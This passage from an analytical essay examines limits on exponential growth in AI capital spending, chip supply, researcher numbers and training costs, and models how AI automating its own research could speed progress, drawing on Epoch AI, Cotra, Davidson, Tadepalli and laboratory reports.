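| 5% | 12 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 17 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 37%, America's defense share in 1943 | 27 | 13 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 34 | 16 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

With a headroom of ten, a 10% error in the growth gap changes the estimated time by about 10%, while a 10% error in the ceiling changes it by only about 4%. Whenever the headroom is above 2.7, the same percentage error matters more in the growth gap than in the ceiling. But people disagree about the ceiling by much more than 10%. Raising it from 2% to 37% makes the estimated time about five times as long, as does cutting spending growth from 100% to 20%.

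When AI spending grows 70% a year, even a large disagreement about its ceiling changes how long that growth can last by only a few years. Doubling the ceiling adds 17 months, and spending would equal the world's entire output in less than ten years. At 20% growth, the same doubling adds more than five years.

AI could also enlarge the economy it draws on. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. It defines explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate, or roughly 30% a year. If the world economy grew that fast from now on, capital expenditure would reach 10% of it in 8.6 years instead of 4.8. A single doubling of world output would delay that point by only 17 months. The extra growth would have to arrive within a few years to extend the present trend, but the review's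 estimate covers most of a century.

Profitability also limits AI investment. A company that needs a 10% annual return on equipment lasting five years must earn about 26 cents a year, after running costs, for every dollar it spends on that equipment. If AI capital expenditure settled at 10% of gross world product, AI would therefore have to earn about 12% of gross world product after running costs. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that about half of world output goes to pay for human labor, so AI's earnings would have to equal almost a quarter of what the world's workers are paid. AI could earn that much only by doing a very large amount of the work people now do, or by adding as much new output.

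Demand for AI has grown fast enough to encourage investors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but doubts that any company can sustain such growth.

Chips and electricity may run short before money does. AI already uses about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity. If AI's use of that capacity grew 70% a year and the capacity itself grew 15%, AI would need all of it in less than two years. It could take longer, because part of the growth in spending pays for buildings, power equipment and higher prices instead of more chips.

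As for power, 10% of gross world product in 2031 would be about $15 trillion. At today's $38 billion per gigawatt, that would build 400 gigawatts of data centers in one year. The world now uses an average of about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity, so power companies would have to expand supply by more than a tenth every year for AI alone. Newer chips may cost more per gigawatt, so the same spending would require less power, but probably not enough less to make such growth easy.

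### The leading laboratories' share of the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. In a simple scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power. Their computing power quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

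The 80% ceiling is sensible for this scenario because, at about that point, the two companies would be taking all the growth in the world's computing power. Any further rise in their share would require everyone else to give up chips.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates because they are so close together.

| Growth of the two laboratories | Growth of the world total | Years from 20% to 80% |
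|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | threefold | 2.7 |
| Fourfold | threefold | 4.8 |
| 3.5-fold | threefold | 9.0 |
| Fourfold | 2.2-fold | 2.3 |
| Threefold | threefold | never |

By comparison, a 50% ceiling would give the laboratories 3.2 years, and a 100% ceiling would give them 5.6 years. The laboratories' growth rates are also the less certain part of the calculation. Epoch AI warns that it has too little data to establish a trend for either the laboratories or the industry.

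Growth in the world's stock of AI computing power may already be slowing. The stock tripled in 2025 partly because it was small to begin with. If spending keeps growing 70% a year and chips give 30% more computing per dollar, purchases of computing power will grow 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), and growth in the stock will eventually fall to the same rate. Growth in the laboratories' computing power may slow too. OpenAI expects its data centers to use a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If they reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, their power use will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, though computing power would grow faster than that as chips become more efficient.

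Once the laboratories have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year. With chips improving 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually in the long run (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass 10% of gross world product in less than two and a half years. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

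Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because a fixed yearly budget still adds to the stock and buys better chips each year. The table starts from a stock whose yearly additions have been growing 2.2-fold. It assumes that chips keep improving 30% a year and that nobody retires old ones.

| Years after spending levels off | World's computing power with flat spending | With spending still growing 70% a year |
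|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 53 |

Computing power would still grow more than sevenfold in five years, or 6.4-fold if companies scrapped every chip after five years. But its annual growth rate would fall from 71% in the first year to 38% in the fifth, and eventually to 30%, the rate at which chips improve.

### The AI workforce

The AI research workforce is growing much more slowly than AI's computing power, so the workforce can outgrow the total number of researchers for longer. If the world's 8.9 million researchers in 2018 have increased by 3% a year, close to the earlier OECD rate, there were about 10.9 million in 2025. The roughly 790,000 AI authors and inventors would be 7% of them. If the AI workforce grew 13% a year and the total continued to grow 3%, all the world's researchers would be working on AI in 28 years,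 around 2053.

That date changes a lot with the growth rate, even within the estimated range. At 10% a year, reaching the ceiling would take 40 years, and at 17% about 21. The date also depends heavily on the ceiling. Few people would want every researcher to work on AI, and if AI's share can't pass a fifth of all researchers, the trend can last only 11 more years. Each doubling of the ceiling adds seven and a half years, whereas doubling the ceiling on capital expenditure adds 17 months.

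The leading laboratories would run out of recruits sooner, despite their small size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably have about 3,000 researchers. If that number grew 2.4-fold a year, as total staff at leading laboratories recently did, it would equal the number of all the world's AI authors and inventors in seven and a half years. At OpenAI's long-run growth rate of 62% a year, reaching that point would take about 15 years. Long before then, the laboratories would have to train people from other fields or leave more of the work to AI systems.

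### Price and the limits of science

Price's 1963 warning rested on this kind of calculation. Science had grown about tenfold every half-century, or 4.7% a year. According to The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he compared more than 250 years of this growth to adolescence. The signs that made him think this period was ending included trouble recruiting scientists, a literature too large to manage and the size of government research budgets, according to The New York Review of Books.

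The formula shows how long science could have kept growing at the rate in his figures. With 2% of the American labor force in science, the number of scientists doubling every 10 to 15 years, and the labor force growing 1.5% a year, science would have employed 10% of the labor force after 30 to 51 years, between 1993 and 2014, and all of it after 72 to 125 years.

Science's share didn't keep rising at that pace. Even with a doubling every 15 years, scientific workers would have passed 13% of the American labor force by 2024. Research spending, which is easier to track over such a long period, was only 3.45% of GDP that year.

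The physicist David Goodstein wrote in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that the exponential growth of science had stopped decades earlier and that scientists mistook the golden era of 1950 to 1970 for normal times. According to an excerpt published by Digital Scholarship, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim later found that scientific publications still appeared to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

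Goodstein was writing about American careers, universities and funding, while Wagner and Kim counted publications worldwide, so both can be right. Data on research spending support Wagner and Kim. Worldwide spending has grown 4.6% a year in real terms since 2000, a rate of tenfold every 51 years, which is almost exactly Price's historical rate. Spending could grow that fast while its share of the world economy rose only slowly, because the economy was growing too.

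### Training costs and American GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown's CSET, made a similar argument about AI in *AI and Compute*. They started from OpenAI's 2018 report that the computing power used to train record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than 11-fold growth a year.

They priced computing at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for a day's work by a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second. At that price, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost at least $1.65 million to train, and probably about $4.6 million in practice. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would cost over $450 million to train. The next table shows when the trend would have reached larger sums.

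| What one training run would cost as much as | Date |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as Lohn and Musser priced it ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| American GDP, constant computing prices | June 2026 |
| American GDP, computing per dollar doubling every four years | November 2026 |
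| American GDP, computing per dollar doubling every two years | May 2027 |

The headroom formula gives the same result. American GDP was about 50,000 times the implied cost of a model at the end of 2021, and at that growth rate the cost would equal GDP in four and a half years.

Cheaper computing was therefore a weak objection to this extrapolation. Even if computing per dollar had doubled every two years, which is faster than the recent pace, the trend would have ended only 11 months later.

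The Apollo figure appears to be wrong, but the error hardly matters. Lohn and Musser took the program's yearly cost as 2.2% of GDP, but it peaked at about 0.4%. The 2.2% matches Apollo's share of federal spending in 1966. Correcting the percentage lowers the benchmark to about $80 billion, which the trend would have reached only eight months earlier.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, and suspected it already had. They were right. If the trend had continued, a training run would have cost about $690 billion by the end of 2024. The final run for GPT-4.5 probably cost around $390 million, about 1/1,800 as much.

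The original trend was also too steep, because it came from a small number of record-setting models. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites a later analysis with more data that found a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, and starting from GPT-3's more realistic cost of $4.6 million, training costs would reach American GDP in 2031, or in 2034 if chips improve by 30% a year. Changing the growth rate and the starting point moved the date much further than any reasonable change in the ceiling would.

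In Lohn and Musser's study, the supply of chips was a limit as well as money. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. By December 2025, training a single model that kept up with the trend would have taken all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by only a year.

They also expected technical trouble from dividing one model among many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of 2021, used 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that models like GPT-3 could be spread across many more. But the final training run for GPT-4.5 probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips.

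They were less successful in predicting where progress would come from, expecting a shift away from ever more computing power and toward better algorithms and specialized applications. Algorithms did improve quickly, but leading models' training compute also kept growing 4- to 5-fold a year, which shows that growth can remain very fast even after a trend too fast to sustain has ended.

### Caps on spending

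Forecasters have also tried to estimate directly how high AI spending can go. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when there would be enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023. Between those two dates, superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered similar questions in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar compares their answers with Cotra's.

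| Forecast | Most expensive training run | Growth after that | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | doubling about every two years until 2040, then slower | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by 2024 | doubling every 8.4 years | none stated |
| Davidson, 2023 | not compared here | share of the world's AI chips triples yearly until it hits a limit, then spending doubles about every three years | 1% of world GDP |

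Cotra based her figures on what companies could pay. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values near $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half of that value. She concluded that one of these companies might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040. She took the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents for her long-run cap, though neither reached half of the 1% she allowed.

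Her $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of about two and a half if GPT-4.5 was the most expensive run by early 2025. The superforecasters were much further off in the other direction. The growth rate they predicted implies that the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that 25 years earlier. Some of them had argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million and that major companies were cutting back. They relied too heavily on recent costs and didn't give enough weight to what companies could afford.

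Davidson treated rising spending as two processes. First, a laboratory uses a growing fraction of the world's AI chips for its largest training run. In 2023 he thought this fraction could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 it could rise only another 10- to 100-fold. Second, total spending on AI computing grows. He expected it to double about every three years, based on chip sales, the time it takes to build a factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. Once the fraction reaches its limit, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as this total.

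Total spending has grown faster than he expected. At 70% a year, the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies doubles in about 16 months. Some of that money pays for buildings, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

No training run has reached either cap yet. If the cost of the largest run rose 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4.5's $390 million, it would reach Cotra's cap in 2030 and Davidson's, which is about four times as large, little more than a year later (in late 2031). That growth rate is doubtful, since OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. Total AI capital expenditure is already about 3% of American GDP, three times what Cotra allowed for one training run, so the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor guides to how much an industry will invest when it expects customers to pay.

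Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's check of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Because of that and some smaller errors, they expected effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AI that can do all cognitive work moved from 2043 to 2030.

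### What a slowdown would do to progress

Effective compute would grow more slowly if spending slowed, but it would still grow because chips and algorithms would keep improving. The first row of the table uses the rates that Astral Codex Ten reports for recent years, with training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In the other two rows, spending grows only 5% a year, in line with the economy, and chips improve by 30% a year.

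| | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Spending slows | 1.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.3 |
| Spending and algorithms both slow | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.5 |

The last row uses the pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2018, a period over which Lohn and Musser report a 25-fold gain. Algorithmic progress could well slow along with spending, since researchers need computing power to find better methods and some methods only help in larger models. If it did, the gain from a hundredfold increase would take almost three times as long as it does now.

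Davidson gets a similar result from his own assumptions. Before allowing for research done by AI, he expects effective compute to grow about fivefold a year while laboratories can still raise their share of the world's chips, and about 2.5-fold a year once they can't. He also expects companies to spend more on designing better chips. In his model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles computing per dollar about five times, so shifting money from buying more chips to designing better ones could still speed up progress. This would take time, because even if annual research spending suddenly began growing 17% a year instead of 5%, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to grow faster than 10% a year.

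Laboratories could soften a slowdown for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research, or from many small training runs to one large one, though both shifts have limits. A slowdown would also give them more reason to look for methods that need less computing, as Lohn and Musser expected. Some important work already needs little computing. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

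## What changes when AI systems do the research

The supply of human researchers limits progress only while people do the research. Training a scientist takes years, but once AI systems can do part of the work, a laboratory can also increase its research effort within months by buying more chips or running its models more cheaply.

### From chips to researcher-equivalents

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that contributes as much as one human researcher. The number a laboratory has depends on its inference compute:

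researcher-equivalents = inference compute for research ÷ inference compute per researcher's worth of work.

Suppose a laboratory gives 100,000 chips to AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. If ten chips do as much work as one researcher, the laboratory has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If better software cuts that to five chips, it has the equivalent of 20,000 without buying more chips. This equivalence holds only for tasks that the agents can do. If they can't choose a promising question to study, running more of them won't help the laboratory choose one.

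MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth of AI and human research effort in researcher-equivalents, using data from early 2025.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running models | 10-fold | the price of a given test score fell 500-fold in under three years |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | growth in the stock of Nvidia chips |
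| AI research effort | 25-fold | the product of the two rows above |
| Human research effort | 1.04-fold | growth in the number of researchers |

By one estimate, AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, because it grows 2,400% a year and human effort grows 4%. Counted in doublings, it is growing about 80 times as fast, since AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once every 18 years.

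The projection assumes that a constant share of inference compute goes to research and that laboratories use every gain to run more copies of a model rather than better models. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second assumption makes their figure too low. But the tenfold gain in efficiency is probably too high, because prices fall partly due to better chips, which the growth in inference compute already includes. An estimate that excludes cheaper hardware puts the gain at 3.2-fold, in which case AI research effort would grow eightfold a year.

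The next table shows total research effort if AI starts at 1% of human effort and its work simply adds to people's. Human effort in year 0 is set to 1.

| Year | AI effort grows 8-fold a year | AI effort grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 157 |
| 4 | 42 | 3,900 |

Total research effort hardly changes until AI contributes almost as much as people do, and then it rises abruptly. A small AI contribution today is therefore weak evidence that AI will still contribute little in three years.

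In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort. They calculate that this ten-million-fold increase would bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual pace. Even if progress rose only with the logarithm of effort, technology would improve by almost 20% a year at the end of that decade, though this figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Both calculations treat AI's thinking as a full substitute for human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for experiments, equipment and physical labor would slow progress, but expect simulations and better-designed experiments to make up for much of this.

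### Solomonoff's infinity point

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early mathematical version of this idea in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a community of human-level AI researchers that needs four years to double its own speed. Working twice as fast, it doubles its speed again in two years, then in one, then in six months. If this pattern continues, the periods add up to eight years, when the speed would become infinite. Solomonoff called this date the infinity point. Since no physical system can be infinitely fast, the model must stop being accurate by then.

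His result holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. The outcome differs if progress gets harder, as it has in every field with a difficulty exponent above zero. The table uses the returns to research, *r*, and assumes that parallel work causes no duplication.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Years taken by the first four doublings | Infinity point |
|---|---|---|
| Progress never gets harder (Solomonoff) | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | after 8 years |
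| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | after 14 years |
| 1.07 | 4, 3.8, 3.7, 3.5 | after about 90 years |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | never; growth is steady |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | never; growth slows |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above one, and it accelerates slowly if *r* is barely above one. The dates also depend on how long the first doubling takes. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every nine months. Starting from that pace, an *r* of 1.07 would put the infinity point about 17 years away.

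Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

### How much a better model has to help

AI is still far from doing all research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to help today's researchers. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if

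*r* × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1,

where the points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the growth of effort and efficiency is in natural logarithms.

The calculation assumes that *r* is one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With an *r* of one, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

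Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold over 16 points works out to an estimated actual gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, so each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows without more people or chips.

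Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Meeting the threshold would take roughly a 12-fold gain.

Feedback can substantially increase efficiency growth even below the threshold. At 9% per point, the same growth in researchers and chips would produce about 2.3 times as much long-run efficiency growth as it would without feedback. At 4%, it would produce about 1.4 times as much.

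The comparison between 9% and 15% also depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 1.89, the central estimate for language models described earlier, the threshold falls to 8% and the 9% gain meets it. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 31%. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added a gain of about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence that acceleration wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period than that it isn't self-sustaining now.

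A laboratory's spending provides another check. If the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, each point raises research effort by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by how much extra inference compute one point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a point is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Even at 30%, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI models for each point to add 15% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues believe laboratories still spend little on running models compared with staff and experiments, though no laboratory publishes the share.

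Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two steps of training each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. AI might also get much better at tasks with quick, clear results, such as optimizing code, without improving as fast at most other work. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate while the wider economy changed little.

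### How human tasks restore the limit

If some research tasks still need people, the number of human researchers limits progress again. Suppose a laboratory has *L* human researchers, and its AI systems supply *X* researcher-equivalents on a fraction *a* of research tasks. If progress needs all the tasks and one can only partly replace another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5),

research effort = 1 ÷ [*a*² ÷ *X* + (1 − *a*)² ÷ *L*].

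This is a case of Tadepalli's model. It applies while AI has enough researcher-equivalents to do its share of the tasks. When AI has fewer, people also work on those tasks, and research effort is *L* + *X*. The table shows the result for 1,000 human researchers.

| AI researcher-equivalents | Effort if AI can do half the tasks | Effort if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
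| 10,000 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 55,000 |
| 1 million | 4,000 | 93,000 |
| unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, no amount of computing power raises research effort more than fourfold. All 1,000 people move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as many people. The automated tasks no longer slow the research, which doubles research effort again. Only hiring more people or automating more tasks can raise this limit. Hiring twice as many people doubles it, while automating half of the remaining tasks quadruples it.

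In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a draft for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Benjamin Jones (the coauthor of Jones and Summers, not the growth economist) applies the same reasoning to research in general. He starts from American and OECD data in which about a third of research spending goes to things other than labor, and asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at their tasks.

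| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Initial rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.4 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| Those and a quarter of today's human tasks | 4 times |
| Those and half of today's human tasks | 9 times |
| Those and 90% of today's human tasks | 225 times |

Progress in his model is at first proportional to research spending. Unlimited intelligence applied to the tasks machines do today would therefore speed up progress no more than raising the world's research intensity from 2% to 4.5%, a level below South Korea's. The gains fade over time if ideas get harder to find.

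These multiples depend on how well progress in one task can make up for a lack of progress in another. With an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds instead of one-half, the multiple of 2.25 rises to 3.4. Benjamin Jones bases his choice partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study looked at differences between people, not machines. He also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced anywhere near that much faster.

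The limit should be weakest in mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and stronger in drug development, where much of the work is experiments. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but still need chips and time.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the table for 1,000 researchers, research effort rises without limit only if AI both takes over more tasks (which Tadepalli calls capability) and does more work on them (efficiency). Tadepalli shows that progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researcher-equivalents spreads over more tasks, and total research effort can't exceed that number plus the number of human researchers.

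He expresses each as a return, the number of times it doubles for every doubling of cumulative research. An explosion requires both returns to be above one. The efficiency return is 1.07, which is the *r* for AI software that he calculated from efficiency and staff growth.

The capability return measures how fast the human limit rises as research accumulates. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, doubled every 131 days after 2023. Tadepalli uses METR's 96 test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing growth due to more computing power, he calculates that each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5. With his elasticity of 0.61, each doubling of research therefore raises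 the human limit about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings.

Both central estimates meet the condition, but the efficiency estimate does so only narrowly. To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in published research:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
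| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The ranges were chosen to cover existing estimates, not to reflect how likely each value is, so the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for finding the main uncertainty. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

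The narrow margin disappears if research input includes computing power as well as staff. If that input tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return would be 0.84 and the condition would fail. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. METR's tasks may not represent AI research, since much of that research is deciding what to do next.

His results are consistent with the 9% estimate, because feedback can be too weak today and strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much feedback there is now, while people still do most of the work. The two conditions describe what happens eventually, after AI has taken over a large part of research.

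### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far each was automated. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

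If AI could do 26% of tasks and people did the rest, unlimited computing power would multiply research effort by at most 1.8 in the example above, or by at most 2.2 with Tadepalli's elasticity. These limits are consistent with Anthropic's report that it has seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The figures also suggest slower automation than Tadepalli estimates. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, or about 44% a year. His estimates imply a fall of about 92% a year, and his capability condition requires one of about 52%. Six months is too short to be conclusive, and leading a task is a stricter test than being able to do it. Still, the capability return of 3.45 seems less certain given this comparison.

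Measured gains are much larger for single activities. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code took half an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has since become the constraint.

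AI is also improving at research work that people might have expected to keep doing themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

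OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Before June, AI agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday.

The monthly doubling of researchers' spending on coding agents mentioned earlier is Epoch AI's estimate, not OpenAI's. The growth was uneven. In OpenAI's chart, which Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending stayed near $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase came from one better model and may not repeat every month.

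Spending and running time measure input rather than results, so a night that an agent spends on a bad idea counts in full. Even if every agent workday were as good as a researcher's, the gain would depend on which tasks agents can do. With 3.1 researcher-equivalents per person on 26% of tasks, research effort would be 1.76 times what people achieve alone. An unlimited number of agents would raise this only to 1.83 times, so at that level of automation a laboratory would gain little from running more agents on the same tasks.

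### Computing power for research or for customers

As AI takes over more tasks, computing power replaces people as the main limit on the pace of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario for full automation, in which computing power is the only limit. Research effort then depends on how many chips a laboratory has and what share of them it uses for research.

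AI research agents run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments or for serving customers. If the laboratory moved chips from experiments to agents, it would have more ideas but less computing power to test them.

The share of research compute used by AI agents has been rising too fast for the trend to last. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at no more than 1%. If the share is now 5% and doubles every month, agents will use all of the company's research compute in a little over four months. After that, they could get more only if the company bought more chips or diverted them from serving customers.

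A laboratory could speed up its research by taking chips from customers, but only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading laboratory gives half of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Under its assumptions, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace of progress at a given level of model capability. Moving the customers' entire share to making models more capable would speed up progress by only about 38%. The paper also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so ordinary growth would supply as much extra computing power for research in less than half a year.

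The actual shares leave similar room for growth. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI could at most double its research compute by diverting chips from customers, and Anthropic could increase its own by about half. Even if the five leading laboratories used every AI chip in the world for research, their research compute would rise only four- to fivefold, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the 2025 pace.

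Serving fewer customers also means less money for chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and pays for each year's chips with the previous year's revenue. Suppose also that each unit serving customers brings in enough revenue to pay for six units the next year.

| Research compute | Half of chips for research | 80% of chips for research |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 50 | 80 |
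| Next year | 150 | 96 |
| The year after | 450 | 115 |

The laboratory that favors research leads for the first year and then falls far behind. The choice is less stark in practice because investors let a company buy chips before it has earned the money. A laboratory that expected its AI to speed up research within months might still accept losing customers, but it would then depend on investors to fund nearly all of its next chips.
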